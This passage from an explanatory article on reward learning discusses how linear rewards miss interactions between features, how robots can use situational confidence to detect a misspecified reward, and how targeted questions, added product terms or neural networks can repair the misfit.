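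The better evidence is which pairs of exhibits interacted most. Rusu and colleagues compared each pair's interaction with how strongly visitors who came close to one exhibit tended to come close to the other. Across the 78 pairs, the correlation was 0.52, and it remained after they adjusted for the distance between exhibits. The linear reward's correlation of −0.07 is uninformative because its interactions are zero by construction.

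Even the correlation of 0.52 does not show that anyone valued two exhibits in combination. If some visitors liked both bowls and vases and others liked neither, the same people would approach both kinds of exhibit even if each person's reward were a simple sum.

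## How can the misfit be noticed, and what is the least that must be added?

A close match with the demonstrations is poor evidence that a learned reward is right. The robot that learned from an owner who always opened both curtains could predict that owner almost perfectly, but its reward was wrong on the morning when the mechanism broke. A bad match is also hard to interpret, because most learning methods allow for human error, so the mismatch can be attributed to the demonstrator's carelessness.

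### How carelessness can explain a misfit

Many learners use the maximum entropy model with an extra number, β, for how reliably the person chooses good paths:

P(path) = e^(β w·f) / Z

Here f is the path's feature total, and the weight vector w has length 1, so β alone sets the scale. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very large β they almost never make a mistake.

The best-fitting β is zero for the owner who opens both curtains on half the mornings and closes both on the rest, whatever the direction of w. It is also zero for an owner who sets each curtain at random. The designer can tell the two apart by counting how often the curtains match, since random settings have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching on ten mornings in a row. But matching is not on the feature list, so the designer has to think of checking it.

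A robot can make a related mistake when it looks for features that the person taught badly. Merker and colleagues assume that demonstrations vary little in the features people attend to and a lot in the ones they neglect. Their robot names the features that vary and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. The driver who goes fast on open roads and slowly past schools always pays attention to speed, but speed still varies a lot in the demonstrations and would vary just as much in new ones. A linear learner might then conclude that the driver hardly cares about speed.

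### Estimating how well any weights explain a person

Bayesian learners usually fix β in advance and estimate which weights are most probable. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues objected that this does not test whether any of the candidate weights are correct. They proposed that a robot learn less from a physical correction when no candidate explains it well. Their longer study, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), extends the idea to demonstrations.

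Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's situational confidence. When the robot learns from demonstrations, it computes a joint probability for each pair of w and β. If every w is most probable at a low β, the robot can stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input.

In a test of this, 12 people guided a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features were movement efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop.

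| What people tried to do | Was it a feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right weights for 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence in all weights |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High confidence in avoiding the laptop for some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, correct from all 12 together |

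The last two rows show both kinds of error. From the new starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so a wrong reward explained them well. In the table task, the feature added up the distance at every point on the path, so the best path lowered the cup to table height at once. People lowered it gradually, which made them look careless.

Corrections require a faster method, because the robot has to respond while the person is pushing it. The robot compares the push u with u*, the smallest push that would have changed the features by the same amount:

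β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of joints and λ is the penalty on effort. Suppose k = 7, λ = 1 and a push of size 1 would have been enough. A push of size 1.1 then gives a β of about 17, while a push of size 3 gives 0.44. The large push suggests that the person was trying to change something outside the feature list. Bobu and colleagues used recorded pushes with known purposes to work out how to convert β into g, the probability that the features explain the push. They then multiply the usual update to the weights by roughly g.

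In a study with 12 participants, the robot carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and people corrected it. When the robot had the relevant feature, estimating β instead of fixing it made no significant difference to the final error. When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β gave a significantly lower error, and participants reported less unintended learning. The robot avoided learning a false preference but still did not learn the missing one.

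*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on a simulated seven-jointed robot arm that helps a person steer it towards a goal. When the person headed for a goal that the robot did not know, its belief in one of the known goals quickly rose to 1, while its confidence in every goal stayed low. This can happen because beliefs must add up to 1. If two known goals give the observed movement probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.000001, the first gets a belief of 0.99 even though it explains the movement badly. When the robot used its confidence, it left the person in control, then asked for demonstrations and learned the new goal.

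These experiments removed whole features or goals, not combinations. The curtain example suggests that the method could also detect a missing combination, but only from varied data. A single morning gives high confidence in two weights, both positive if both curtains were open and both negative if both were closed. Only the two mornings together give low confidence in all weights. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that low confidence can come from a missing feature or a wrong model of human error, and that their method cannot distinguish the two.

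### Asking the person directly

A few well-chosen questions can identify the cause, and answering them takes less physical effort than giving more demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared two groups of 12 people who had been told which feature the robot was unsure about. People who chose between two simulated movements rated the physical demand at 3.8, while those who guided a real arm by hand rated it at 31.7. Overall workload did not differ significantly.

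**Combinations.** One can test two features by asking a person about all four combinations while keeping everything else the same. For example, one can ask whether they want a tea bag in a cup of hot water, and whether they want one in an empty cup. No weights fit if the answers are opposite, or if the person has a preference in one case and is indifferent in the other.

Some interactions between features don't change how a person ranks single outcomes, as with health and wealth in Bacchus and Grove's example. One way to detect them is to ask whether the person would rather have tea on one morning and an empty cup on the other, or a dry tea bag on one and plain hot water on the other. Both plans contain one tea bag and one helping of hot water, so without discounting, every weighted sum gives them equal totals. If the person prefers either plan, no choice of weights fits, provided that they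 judge each morning separately and aren't expressing a taste for variety.

**Context.** The designer can pose the same choice in two contexts, such as driving fast or slowly on an open road and then near a school. Opposite answers rule out every fixed weight on speed. If the answers agree, the preference may still be stronger in one context, so the designer should add a drawback to the preferred option and ask again. For example, the designer can ask whether the detour round the stove is worth taking, once with the stove hot and once with it off. Opposite answers again rule out every fixed weight.

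A preference about order can be detected by asking someone to compare two runs that have equal feature totals but opposite orders. For example, one run goes to the pickup point and back, then to the drop-off point and back, and the other makes the same two trips in the opposite order. If the reward is undiscounted, a preference for either run rules out every choice of weights, and when the two runs consist of exactly the same moves, it also rules out every other Markov reward on position.

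The runs have to be complete. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) found that the total reward within a clip predicted people's choices less well than regret, which measures how far the clip departs from the best possible decisions. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and one two-step clip heads towards the goal while another heads away from it. Both total −2, but a person would probably prefer the first, for reasons unrelated to order. Knox and colleagues show that the two measures agree when the result of each move is certain and both runs start in the same state and continue until the task ends.

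How the question directs the person's attention also matters. In some tests in *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot told people which feature to focus on and modelled their answers as depending only on that feature. This helped the robot learn the feature's weight, but it would prevent the robot from detecting interactions between features. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

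### When answers are noisy

If people make mistakes, a single pair of answers can lead the designer to see a reversal that does not exist. Suppose someone prefers driving fast in both settings but gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. The two answers will differ 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of the time. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer reduces this to 1.7 per cent. Ten features make 45 pairs, so checking them all this way takes 450 answers and still has a 54 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. It is better to test only the pairs that seem likely to interact.

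The order question needs a stricter standard, because a person with a linear reward is indifferent between the runs and may answer at random. If the person chooses the same run at least nine times out of ten, chance is an unlikely explanation, because random answers would be that consistent only about 2 per cent of the time. Letting people answer "equal" would also help. All these figures assume that errors are independent, but someone who has misunderstood a question may answer it wrongly every time.

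Fitting a logistic model does not by itself reveal the contradiction. If the driver chooses fast ten times on open roads and slow ten times near schools, the best single weight on speed is zero, which gives the 20 answers a probability of about one in a million. Adding the product of context and speed as a second feature can bring that probability close to 1. Comparing the two fits on answers the program has not learned from is a reasonable way to decide whether to keep the extra term.

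### The smallest repair

Each of these preferences needs only one product.

| Preference | Least addition to the features | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tea bag and hot water together | b × h | None |
| Fast on open roads, slow near schools | c × v | A sensor or map, if the state does not record schools |
| Pickup before drop-off | m × b, where m records the pickup and b the drop-off point | Twice as many states |

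For any two yes-or-no features, adding their product as a feature is enough, because its weight can be set to the result of the interaction test. Longer sequences need a reward machine with more nodes.

Adding every product of features in advance increases the number of demonstrations needed. Ten yes-or-no features have 10 weights. Adding all 45 pairs brings the total to 55, and including every possible conjunction brings it to 1,023. By Abbeel and Ng's formula, with a 5 per cent allowance for failure, 55 weights require about 7 times as many demonstrations as 10, and 1,023 require about 180 times as many. If only three pairs interact, 13 weights are enough. But testing pairs can miss a preference that involves three features. Someone who needs a cup, a tea bag and hot water will show no interaction between the tea bag and the hot water if there is no cup.

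Adding terms can also let several different rewards fit the same data equally well. Suppose the demonstrations compare only tea with an empty cup. The features b, h and b × h then change together, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. A weight of 1 on the product fits, but so does a weight of 1/2 on each ingredient. A learner that penalizes large weights will assign 1/3 to each of the three, and so give a dry tea bag a third of the reward it gives tea. As with the curtains, the learner needs data on each ingredient alone as well as on the two together. With 1,023 weights, 200 comparisons leave at least 823 independent ways to change the weights without affecting the fit.

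In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) show experimentally that too many terms can hurt in practice. They took each task's state variables, added all their squares and products, and selected the features most closely related to the estimated probability of each expert path. In CartPole, a program balances a pole on a moving cart for a maximum score of 500.

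| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.8 | 8.4 | −500.0 |
| All squares and products added | −220.8 | 114.7 | −132.3 |
| Selected features | −216.8 | 454.9 | −134.6 |
| Chosen by hand | −214.1 | 92.9 | −500.0 |

Higher scores are better in every column. Selecting features made a large difference only in CartPole, where Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise or accidental correlations misled the learner that used the full set. The gains over plain state variables come from more than interactions. The squared terms probably matter a lot too, because the best angle for the pole, like the best bath temperature, is in the middle of a range.

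### Does a neural network remove the problem?

A sufficiently large neural network can represent any interaction among its inputs, as Wulfmeier and colleagues' network did in Binaryworld. If the inputs include the presence of a school, it can also learn that speed is good in one place and bad in another. The objection is largely right for preferences of this kind, because nobody has to write down the products of features.

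But the result depends on the network's input. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to infer the preferences of a type of person from examples in its input. The paper analyses a simplified version that first subtracts one option's features from the other's. If both options are near a school, the school feature cancels. The transformer then receives the same input for both of the driver's questions, so it cannot predict opposite answers unless the features already include the product.

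Preferences about order are harder to express. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a network that predicts a reward for each step and aggregates these into a score for a whole clip. It learns from people's choices between clips and from the reasons they give. If each prediction depends only on the current step, and the program adds or averages the predictions, two runs with the same steps in opposite orders must get the same score. More layers or training data cannot change this. The designer has to give the network the history, or at least one bit of memory.

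Some reward models take the history as input. *VLP* (2025) describes a preference model for robot tasks that takes a video of the whole trajectory and an instruction in words, and returns one score. Such a model can in principle score "pickup, then drop-off" above the reverse, but whether it learns to do so depends on its training examples. If every video with both stops shows the pickup first, a model that only checks for both stops fits the training data just as well.

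Scoring whole trajectories does not give the robot the memory its policy needs. If a designer then trains an ordinary per-step reward on those scores, both orders again get the same total.

A network can also be wrong about combinations that are missing from its data, even when it could represent them. The comparisons between tea and an empty cup do not determine the value of a dry tea bag, whether the model is a network or a linear model with a product. Safety rules can create such gaps. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues showed people simulated movements because a real robot with a safety filter would display only acceptable behaviour. They cite a 2026 position paper by Tian, Wu and Bajcsy for the claim that reward models calibrated on data showing only acceptable behaviour give too much reward to behaviour that people reject.

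A more flexible reward model also makes the misfit harder to notice. Bobu and colleagues warn that for almost any single demonstration, a very expressive model may contain a reward that explains it, so confidence stays high even when that reward is wrong. They expect that only a larger, more varied set of demonstrations would expose the error.
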